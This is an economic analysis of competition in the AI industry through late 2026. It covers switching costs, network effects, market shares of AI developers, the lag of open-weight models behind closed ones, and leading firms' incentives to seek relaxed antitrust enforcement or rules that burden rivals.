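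The best measurements of data feedback come from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how much its results improved as it collected more data. They predicted that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing results that users click on from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They describe this prediction as more speculative than their other findings, but it suggests that even a very large advantage in data can improve results only slightly. AI developers keep the equivalent logs private, so the strength of data feedback in chatbots remains conjecture. In *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than standard network effects and less likely to lock customers in.

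### Bargain, then rip-off

Switching costs, unlike network effects, depend on what a customer has invested in a supplier rather than on how many other customers the supplier has. Klemperer's examples include the trouble of moving a bank account and the free flights airlines give frequent flyers. Firms compete hard for new customers and then charge them more once leaving has become difficult, a pattern he calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

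Suppose a service costs $100 a year to provide, and a customer who has used it for a year would lose $50 by switching to a rival. In the second year, the supplier can charge up to $150 before the customer does better with a rival that charges $100. Knowing this, suppliers will compete for the customer by cutting the first year's price to as little as $50. The customer then pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

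Farrell and Klemperer, in *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, call this competition "for the market" and accept that it can sometimes adequately replace ordinary competition. In most models it doesn't fully replace it, and switching costs raise firms' profits. This is partly because customers who expect to be overcharged later respond less to a low price now, so firms gain less from cutting prices. Klemperer acknowledged that there was little convincing evidence from real markets that switching costs raise profits, although laboratory experiments suggested that they do.

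Switching costs do not necessarily lead to a single winner. Suppose a supplier has 80 captive customers and must charge everyone the same price. A $10 cut to attract 20 new customers would cost it $800 in revenue from people who would have stayed anyway. A newcomer with no customers has no such revenue to lose. Klemperer calls the large firm's reluctance to cut prices the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to make large market shares shrink. Entry is harder once a market stops growing, because a newcomer must then take customers from other firms. While AI use is still growing quickly, newcomers can compete for the many customers who do not yet have a supplier.

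Switching costs are another reason not to treat today's low AI prices as proof of lasting competition. A developer that sells below cost might be trying to attract customers who will later find it hard to leave. Charging established customers more than new ones, or raising prices by more than the product improves, would be evidence that the developer is exploiting customers who are locked in.

### Memory, prompts and company data

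A chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and unfinished projects can give more useful answers than one that has to start again. This is called within-user learning. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, without measuring the effect, that it will raise switching costs and concentrate the market unless people can take their history with them.

Whether users can take an AI's memory of them to another product varies. According to *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on privacy, AI products increasingly let users import, export and transfer memory. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's data export appeared to leave out memory entries as of September 2026. Google connects Gemini's memory to its other services, such as its Workspace office software, so a user might be able to export a list of remembered facts and still lose the connection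 to years of email.

Businesses often use models through a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to a developer's model. Redirecting those requests to another developer can be technically simple, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists switching costs that include integrations with other software, prompt libraries, and tests tuned to one model's behaviour.

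These costs matter less to a company with a large bill. Suppose a company needs $60,000 of engineering work to adapt its software to a model that costs half as much. If it now spends $20,000 a month, it will recover the cost in six months, by which time a better model may have appeared. If it spends $1 million a month, it will recover the cost in less than four days. Some companies do switch when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek's models.

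Customers may stay with an expensive model for reasons other than lock-in. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained popular there even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens, against $3) and scored higher on a coding test (72.9 per cent, against 60.4). This may be partly because Google at first limited use of the new model. Fradkin also suggests branding, better integration with coding tools, or qualities that the test did not measure. Of these, only integration is clearly a switching cost.

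*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats a similar pattern as evidence of switching costs. Closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can supply, accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. But OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so customers who pay that much more there probably value something about the closed models, and switching costs can explain only part of the difference.

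Larger companies may find their data harder to move than their prompts. An assistant becomes more useful when a company connects it to its documents, customer records and internal software, but each connection needs security checks and permissions. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that these connections make many businesses dependent on one provider even when several compete. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that storing an agent's memory and searchable data with a provider raises the cost of switching, so customers could find it harder to leave even as token prices fall. Neither paper estimates that cost for a typical company.

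Cloud contracts can add to lock-in. A company that has promised to spend a certain amount with one cloud provider has a reason to buy its AI there too. If the cloud sells several developers' models, this favours the cloud provider more than any one developer, because customers can change models without changing clouds. Microsoft's cloud was at first tied to OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's, according to Demirer and colleagues.

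### How much multi-homing is there?

Economists have better evidence on multi-homing than on most of these switching costs. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most firms that used several models still used one for over 90 per cent of their usage, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these firms were experimenting with alternatives. The researchers counted models rather than developers, so the share could include firms that used two OpenAI models.

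A second supplier can put competitive pressure on the first even if it gets little of the work, because a company that has already tested a rival's model and approved its security can switch faster after a price rise than one starting from nothing. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make switching easier by giving software one connection to many models, typically for a fee of about 5 per cent. Still, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), only 11 per cent of corporate teams changed provider in a year, and companies more often add a provider than replace one.

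*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American consumers who use AI assistants. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 per cent relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Someone who already writes code with Claude and plans holidays with ChatGPT can shift more work to either without starting again. Those who have tried a second assistant but don't divide their tasks this way mostly stay with one product. The survey cannot fully separate those who think that product is the best from those who have never got round to leaving.

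### What search defaults suggest about AI assistants

Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices, although changing the default takes only a few clicks. To find out why defaults are worth so much, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2 per cent chose Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58 per cent accepted. After the two weeks, when the payment no longer depended on their choice, a third of those who had switched kept Bing.

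The researchers paid another group to switch to Bing for two days and then left them alone. After two months, 46 per cent of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of those who kept it, 38 per cent said they did so because they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or had been too lazy.

The experiment suggests that switching costs were negligible. Google's default position helped it because many people gave no thought to the setting and never learned that they might like Bing. But this explains only part of Google's dominance. The researchers estimate that removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent, leaving Google with about three-quarters of the market.

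One part of this mechanism may be weaker for AI assistants, because most people in Zou's survey had tried more than one, whereas many Google users in the search experiment had little experience of Bing. But both studies recruited people through Prolific, an online survey panel whose members may be more willing than most to try new software. People who have not yet used AI may also accept whichever assistant comes with their phone.

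Inattention could matter as much for AI assistants as it does in search. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini gave switching costs the lowest rating as a reason for their choice, 2.9 out of 5, yet were the least likely to divide tasks between assistants. We would expect these answers if some of them used Gemini because it was already there, but satisfied users might answer the same way. An experiment like the one on Bing could show how many would leave if the default changed, which a survey like this can't.

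A default could be more valuable for an agent than for a chatbot. Anyone can open a rival chatbot in a browser, but an agent that books travel or answers messages needs access to other apps, and the company that controls the phone's operating system can give its own agent better access. Technical restrictions, as well as inattention, would then discourage users from switching. The search experiment did not test such restrictions, and it covered only desktop computers.

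### Will AI products acquire stronger network effects?

The comparison with social networks is weaker because someone who leaves ChatGPT can get the same help elsewhere no matter how many people remain, whereas leaving Facebook means losing touch with friends who stay. If the strength of the network effect, b, is 0.5 instead of 5, the leader's advantage in the 80–20 market falls from 3 units to 0.3, which a rival could overcome with a modest improvement in quality.

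Researchers disagree about how large b is. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a prediction by Bommasani and colleagues that these markets may avoid the usual trend towards concentration because switching costs are low, network effects are minimal and rivals quickly match each other's abilities. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) treats language models as platforms whose network effects could lock the market into an inferior technology, although it expects rapid progress to prevent any firm from staying dominant. Its argument relies on theories developed for other industries. For today's chatbots, a weak direct effect is more plausible, because it is hard to identify what one user gains when others use the same chatbot.

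Indirect network effects are more plausible. If developers build apps that work only inside the most popular assistant, people will have another reason to choose that assistant, as they do with games consoles. App stores for AI assistants could create this cycle, but any claim that they already have is still conjecture. Developers have less reason to favour the leader if one version of their product works in every assistant.

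A common standard for connecting tools makes that possible. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets an assistant use outside software and data. A company that builds one connection to its calendar or database can use it with any assistant that supports the protocol. This is compatibility in the earlier formula, because users of a small assistant can use the same tools as the leader's users. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* points out that each assistant can still handle logins, model choice and the user's experience in its own way, so a shared protocol does not make products fully interchangeable.

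AI agents might make switching easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that many switching costs are just the labour of migration, which agents could do cheaply. An agent could rewrite a company's prompts for a new model, rebuild its software connections and test the results overnight. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) also expects AI to reduce search and switching costs for customers in other industries, but warns that building agents into the large cloud companies' systems could make businesses more dependent on those companies.

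Cheap labour would not help a customer switch if the old supplier refused to export the customer's history, or if the customer's business partners would not move. Dependence on partners could give AI a direct network effect that chatbots lack. If companies' agents began to negotiate orders and payments with one another through a private system, a firm that left would lose access to the other firms' agents, much as a telephone subscriber who changed networks would lose the people on the old one. An open standard for communication between agents would let the firm leave and keep trading with the others.

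## Is one firm winning the AI market so far?

No firm leads every part of the AI market so far, though agents that trade with one another might one day tie businesses to a single developer. In late 2026, OpenAI has the most users, Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI, and both depend on other companies for most of their computing power. The evidence is better for some markets than others, partly because developers choose which figures to publish.

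### Consumer assistants

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later Google's parent, Alphabet, said that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. An app's monthly count is usually higher than its weekly count, because someone who opens it once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. If half of Gemini's billion users opened it every week and the other half opened it one week in four, its weekly count would be about 625 million.

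Every weekly user is also a monthly user, so OpenAI's monthly count must be at least 1.2 billion. That puts OpenAI ahead of Gemini on either measure, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. OpenAI's total may include products other than ChatGPT, while Alphabet's covers only one app. People who use both assistants appear in both counts.

ChatGPT and Gemini are growing at a similar pace. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so its count has risen by up to half in about a year. Gemini's user count rose by 54 per cent, from 650 million. If the market were tipping towards ChatGPT, we would expect Gemini to be falling behind.

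MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6 per cent of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. These figures fit a market with two large firms better than a market with one. Much of Gemini's share may come from Google's control of Android and its search engine, an advantage that a start-up with an equally good model would not have.

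### Business customers and revenue

Anthropic has few consumer customers, but its sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business customers in April, based on data from Ramp, a corporate spending management company.

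The table compares the two companies' revenue in billions of dollars. The 2026 figures are annualised, meaning they scale recent sales up to a full year. The August figures come from Begeek's *La folle ascension d'Anthropic face à OpenAI* (2026). In the last row, Anthropic's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's figure is the level it was approaching in late November, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's comparison of the two companies.

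| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual revenue | 4.5 | 13.1 | 26% |
| August 2026, annualised | 65 | 40 | 62% |
| October–November 2026, annualised | 81 | about 70 | 54% |

The dates in the last row do not match exactly, so its percentage is rough. Even so, the lead changed hands within a year and then narrowed within three months. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 144 per cent in the second quarter and by 47 per cent in the third, to $17.0 billion, based on figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks model quality was part of the reason, since customers disliked several Claude models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If so, business customers respond quickly when a rival's model improves, at least in their new spending.

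Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September, according to its prospectus. Customers from a year earlier were therefore spending roughly nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. This is a hint that existing customers have mostly stayed, but when nearly every customer's use of AI is growing, a customer can move part of its work to OpenAI and still spend far more with Anthropic.

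Comparing two companies also leaves out much of the market. Google sells Gemini alongside its other services and has announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The analyst Azeem Azhar estimates in an interview, Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Anthropic could have earned at most about $21 billion in that period, less than a fifth of the total.

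### Where new models find their customers

The lead in model quality has changed hands faster than the lead in revenue. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led a combined index of benchmark scores for roughly a year. Claude 3.5 and then Gemini 1.5 Pro took the lead from about April 2024, and later changes came more often and by smaller margins. We need usage data to know whether customers switch to the best model.

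Fradkin collected daily usage figures for 249 models on OpenRouter between 11 January and 11 April 2025, then checked how each new model affected its competitors' usage. Customers took up each new model quickly, and its usage settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but usage of DeepSeek's, OpenAI's and Meta's models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, with no obvious loss to the competing models that Fradkin examined.

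This is a before-and-after comparison, so a large app that joined OpenRouter in the same week as a release could distort it. The marketplace was also small. By April 2025 its customers were spending a little over $200,000 a day, or about $73 million a year, which is less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The data also exclude ChatGPT's own users and those of Cursor, a popular coding tool.

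Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, then extended the work to all of 2025. They added records of business customers on Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025, which probably cover more established companies but mostly show use of OpenAI's models. On OpenRouter, they found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet took usage from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. MIT FutureTech's 2026 workshop summary, *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, repeats the finding that new models rarely draw their demand from other developers' customers. The study's 2026 successor, by Demirer and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, again reports frequent turnover among the leading developers.

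These findings seem to conflict, because the leaders changed often even though customers rarely moved between developers. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at 50 per cent in early 2025, Google reached just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after late August. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60 per cent of usage, and none of them had existed in February.

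The likely answer is growth. Usage on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in three months, according to Fradkin's figures. A developer that started with half the usage could have kept all of it and still ended with about 10 per cent of the total if it added none. Turnover among the leading developers is therefore weaker evidence of switching than it looks. Once growth slows, developers will have to take existing customers from one another, which these studies suggest they have seldom done. Competition could then weaken even if no firm changes its behaviour.

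OpenRouter was also concentrated at any given moment. The largest developer held between 25 and 50 per cent of usage and the second between 15 and 30. If the top two had 40 and 25 per cent, they would add 1,600 + 625 = 2,225 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, well over the US agencies' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. Individual uses were even more concentrated. Translation scored close to 8,000, about the same as a market where one firm has 89 per cent and another has 11. Demirer and colleagues caution that they chose these categories to study usage patterns, and that a court might define the market differently.

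### Coding tools

Programming made up nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, so the study is most informative about it. The index for programming was between 3,000 and 5,000, about what two or three equal firms would produce. Anthropic held its lead among programmers by replacing Claude with newer versions, which they adopted soon after release. In the second half of 2025, it lost that lead to a recent entrant, xAI, whose Grok Code Fast 1 was quick and cheap.

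Some coding tools make that kind of change easy because they are independent of any model developer. Cline and Roo Code, the two biggest apps on OpenRouter in April 2025, let programmers choose among models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in both, Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also had substantial use. A developer that sells its own coding tool has more control over which models the tool offers.

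These facts fit a market with a few winners and a changing leader. That judgement is less certain because the detailed figures stop in December 2025 and leave out Cursor and most use of the developers' own tools.

### How close are open-weight models?

A leading developer has less room to raise its price if customers can download a nearly equivalent model and run it anywhere. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka takes each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

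On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open-weight model appeared. When they were released, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These lags show no steady trend.

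The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A company that will not use a Chinese model for security or legal reasons therefore faces a gap of about six months instead of three.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not available to train on. Public tests may therefore overstate how well open-weight models perform, and businesses could notice a wider gap in their own work than Raschka's 93 days.

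Price, however, favours open-weight models, which Demirer and colleagues estimate cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Even so, their share of OpenRouter usage rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to only 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December, which also suggests that customers value something in closed models besides test scores. The discount may also be smaller for the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price.

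Business access to models is therefore best seen as two connected markets. A few firms are winning at the frontier, where Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models. The number of closed developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the total number of developers, most of them offering open-weight models, roughly doubled over the year to 85. Behind the frontier, the market is close to open competition, which limits what the leaders can charge for any task that a model from a few months ago can do.

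### Models that nobody can buy

All these comparisons count from a model's public release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. If a developer used a model internally for three months before release, an open-weight model that matched it three months after release would be six months behind.

Parekh reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models are tied on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI has also published a chart that includes an unreleased model. The chart shows log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Parekh reads the scores as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.73 for the internal model. The improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model is larger than the improvement between the two public models. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal models are also tied,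 because each company measures perplexity on its own data.

A developer could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and any lead this gave it would not show up in sales or user numbers until it released a product based on that model. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus, Rijo reports, that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Several developers may be at that point, and the race could then stay close. But if only one were, the market shares of late 2026 would be a poor guide to those of 2027.

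### Chips and cloud computing

The chip market is the part of the AI industry that comes closest to having one winner. Nvidia had an estimated 98 per cent share of data-centre graphics processors, but that estimate dates from early 2024 and excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips, so a frontier developer can already do some of its work without Nvidia.

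In cloud computing, the facts are consistent with a few firms winning at the largest scale. By November 2026 Anthropic's commitments to suppliers had grown to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure. Google's cloud accounted for $121.3 billion, or about 14 per cent, so Anthropic does not depend on any one cloud for everything. But it is not in a strong position to bargain when it needs capacity quickly. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones.

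Far more companies compete to run open-weight models for customers than closed ones. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies offering to run models on OpenRouter in late 2024 and 90 a year later. At least ten of them offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models. Most closed models were available from only one company, and when several companies sold the same closed model, they charged nearly identical prices.

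Prices differed widely even among companies running the same open-weight model. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a company that cut its price by 10 per cent would sell about 12 per cent more tokens, so its revenue would barely change and its costs would rise. We would expect customers to respond more strongly to price when the model is the same. Differences in speed and reliability may partly explain why they don't, since the cheapest company is not always the fastest.

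### Why low prices settle little

The lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. But the average price customers paid stayed roughly level through 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens, because they kept moving to better models. Closed developers seldom change the price of an existing model and usually compete by offering a better one for about the same price.

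A price can fall for different reasons. Suppose a developer cuts its price from $10 to $2 per million tokens. If its running cost has dropped from $8 to $1, its margin has grown from 20 to 50 per cent of the price, so its market power may be growing even though customers pay less. If its running cost is $3, it loses $1 per million tokens and its investors cover the loss, perhaps expecting higher prices later.

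Investors have covered large losses, including OpenAI's in 2025, although much of the company's spending went on research. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* also interprets simple per-token pricing as a sign that developers are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit.

The subsidy explanation fits Anthropic less well in 2026. Over the first nine months, it made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, after $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its prices therefore roughly covered its costs on average, including research. It could still have lost money on some products and made large profits on others.

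Competition may also lower prices for only some customers. In the Toulouse economists' model, a cheap open-weight rival attracts the customers who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with the premium product. The closed developer does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who are most likely to leave. Average prices then fall, but a bank or drug company that needs the best model may pay as much as before. Parekh notes that OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same list price, $40, for their top models. Two close competitors might reach the same price by undercutting each other, or by each deciding, without any agreement, that a price war was not worth starting.

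## What would a leading AI firm gain from relaxed antitrust enforcement?

Two developers that charge the same price without any agreement could earn more if the law let them agree on a higher one, or let one buy the other. The argument that a leading AI firm has a profit motive for seeking relaxed enforcement rests on four premises:

1. A firm earns more when it has fewer close competitors.
2. Antitrust law blocks some of the cheapest ways to remove competitors or stop competing with them.
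3. The firm can influence how strictly the government applies the law, for less than it stands to gain.
4. The people who would lose are unlikely to stop it.

If all four are true, the firm has a motive to seek relaxed enforcement. But it might not act on that motive, and it may want the same relief for another reason.

### What is it worth to keep a rival out?

Suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A monopolist maximizes its profit by selling 40 units at a price of 60, making 40 on each unit and 1,600 in total. If a rival with the same cost enters and each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given, each sells about 26.7 units. The price falls to about 46.7, and each firm's profit is about 711.

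The incumbent, the firm that already leads the market, therefore loses 889 if the rival enters, while the rival gains only 711. The loss is larger than the gain because competition cuts the two firms' combined profit to 1,422. So the incumbent would outbid the rival for anything that decides whether entry happens, such as a key patent or a scarce supply of chips. Gilbert and Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982.

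Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this assumes the winner of a patent cannot sell it. If the winner can sell, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race. But customers may be no better off, because the incumbent would pay the entrant more for the patent than the entrant could earn by competing. Antitrust law can block such a sale, so the incumbent would still gain from weaker enforcement.

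The lead an incumbent needs to deter rivals depends on how research works. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, even a tiny lead is enough in models where research has predictable results. In models where past research does not affect a firm's chance of making the next discovery, no firm can get ahead, and firms compete hard until one succeeds. Frontier AI does not fit the predictable case well, because the developer with the best AI model has changed often.

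The number of possible entrants also matters. An incumbent facing two possible entrants would have to pay each of them 711 to stay out, since either could earn that as the only entrant. That would leave the incumbent with 178, so it does better to let both in and earn 400, as each firm does in a three-firm market. AI has attracted many entrants, so paying off rivals one at a time looks like a poor strategy. A regulation or chip shortage that shut them all out at once would be worth far more to the leader.

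### Why customers might not resist

If the two competing firms collude, they can sell 40 units between them at the monopoly price and earn 800 each. The difference between what customers are willing to pay and what they do pay falls by about 622. Customers lose the same amount if the incumbent keeps the rival out. If these gains and losses are in millions of dollars and there are 100 million customers, each customer loses about $6, while each colluding firm gains $89 million.

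The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. A customer who might lose $6, for example, has little reason to hire a lobbyist or read a bill. George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain the rules that suit them.

This premise is weaker for AI than for most products. Some customers are large companies that spend millions on models and can afford lawyers. Competitors and state attorneys general can also object, and AI is unpopular with many voters. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026, describes criticism of AI from across the political spectrum. But people worried about jobs or data centres may not notice a change in merger policy.

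### How relaxed enforcement could raise profits

A leading firm could use relaxed enforcement most directly by buying a rival. At a price of 800 in the example, the rival and the incumbent each end up with 89 more than they would by competing. Both therefore want the deal, and the only obstacles are customers and the law. A leader can already buy a very young company without triggering the presumption against mergers, so relaxed enforcement would matter most for purchases of established rivals.

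Exclusive supply deals are less reliably profitable. Suppose the incumbent signs an exclusive deal with the best chip supplier, which raises the rival's cost from 20 to 30. The incumbent's profit rises by 189, to 900, but the rival's falls by 311, to 400. The rival would therefore pay the supplier more to stay available than the incumbent would pay for exclusivity. In this example, the incumbent can outbid the rival only if the deal raises the rival's cost by more than 32, and a rise of 40 would drive the rival out. An incumbent that wants such a deal for commercial advantage therefore probably expects it to severely weaken the rival, which is also when antitrust law is most likely to forbid it.

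Firms could also agree to limit output or research, and an agreement on research could be worth more than one on price. Suppose each of the two competing firms spends 300 of its 711 on research, mostly to keep up with the other. If both halve that spending, each gains 150 without raising its price. A 10 per cent cut in OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending would have saved it $1.9 billion. A developer short of computing power could also use the chips freed from research to serve paying customers. But slower research would also mean forgoing some revenue, because better models attract new customers and lead existing ones to use more.

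Outsiders can make such an agreement unprofitable. If only two of three firms collude to restrict output, the third expands its output, and the colluding firms earn about 356 each, less than the 400 they would have earned by competing. A slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic alone would similarly give Google and the Chinese developers time to catch up. It would make little sense as a purely commercial scheme unless nearly every serious competitor joined or the government restrained the others.

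Finally, relaxed enforcement can mean weaker remedies. Suppose a merger would add 100 a year to a company's profit, and a full remedy, such as selling the overlapping business, would remove that gain. A settlement that lets the company keep 95 is almost as good as winning in court. It also attracts less attention than a decision not to sue, because the government can still announce it obtained concessions.

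### Seeking rules that hurt rivals more

A leading firm can also profit from stricter regulation. If the government requires a licence that costs each firm 800, a rival that expects to earn 711 stays out. The incumbent then earns 1,600 − 800 = 800, which is more than it would have earned in competition without the licence. Any fee between 711 and 889 has this effect. Economists call this tactic raising rivals' costs.

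The tactic can work even if the rival stays in the market. If a rule raises both firms' cost per unit, the incumbent's profit still rises as long as the rival's cost increases by more than twice as much as the incumbent's. For example, if the rule adds 4 to the incumbent's cost and 10 to the rival's, the incumbent's profit rises from 711 to about 747. Asking for such a rule is generally lawful, because US antitrust law does not usually punish companies for petitioning the government. A profit-seeking firm might therefore seek such a rule before seeking an antitrust exemption.

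Critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of doing this in the 2026 dispute over open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Amodei argues that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer cut off a dangerous user or update the safeguards. OpenAI, which has an open model of its own, has warned mainly about distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that closer scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which an industry's leaders shape its rules to protect themselves.

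*Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the charge in detail, arguing that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants and that a start-up with ten employees could not cope with a complex compliance system. It says customers would then have to buy access to a closed model from a company such as Anthropic. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made a similar accusation earlier, when Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks also argues that a federal regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval. Such queues would protect models already on sale.

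These arguments are strongest against rules that apply to everyone, but a rule can exempt small developers from its heaviest duties. California's SB 53 reserves those duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the strictest tests apply only to the most capable models, they slow the leaders and help other companies catch up. A testing rule would also give Anthropic little advantage over its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, because they can afford to comply. Restrictions on releasing weights are harder to defend against the charge that they protect the leaders, because they fall on the companies that keep the leaders' prices down, though they can still address a real danger.

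Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading developers, do not always want the same rules. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state attorney general sue. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions, according to Axios. If both simply wanted to burden smaller rivals, we would expect OpenAI to support the stronger version too.

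### Does political influence change enforcement?

Lobbying is cheap compared with the profits at stake. By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, about one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

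Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, less than it earned in half an hour. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects. The lobbying totals do not show how much any company spent on antitrust.

Companies with fewer competitors have more reason to lobby. Suppose a favourable rule raises demand in the earlier example to P = 110 − Q. A monopolist's profit rises by 425, while two competing firms gain only 378 between them because competition passes more of the benefit on to customers. Each of the two would also rather let the other pay for the lobbying.

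Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested this idea on US companies from 1999 to 2017. They compared the combined lobbying spending of buyer and target before and after mergers. They also used economy-wide merger waves, which affect some companies more than others, to reduce the risk that another change at a company caused both the merger and the lobbying. After an average merger, lobbying spending rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger when the merging companies were big or in the same industry.

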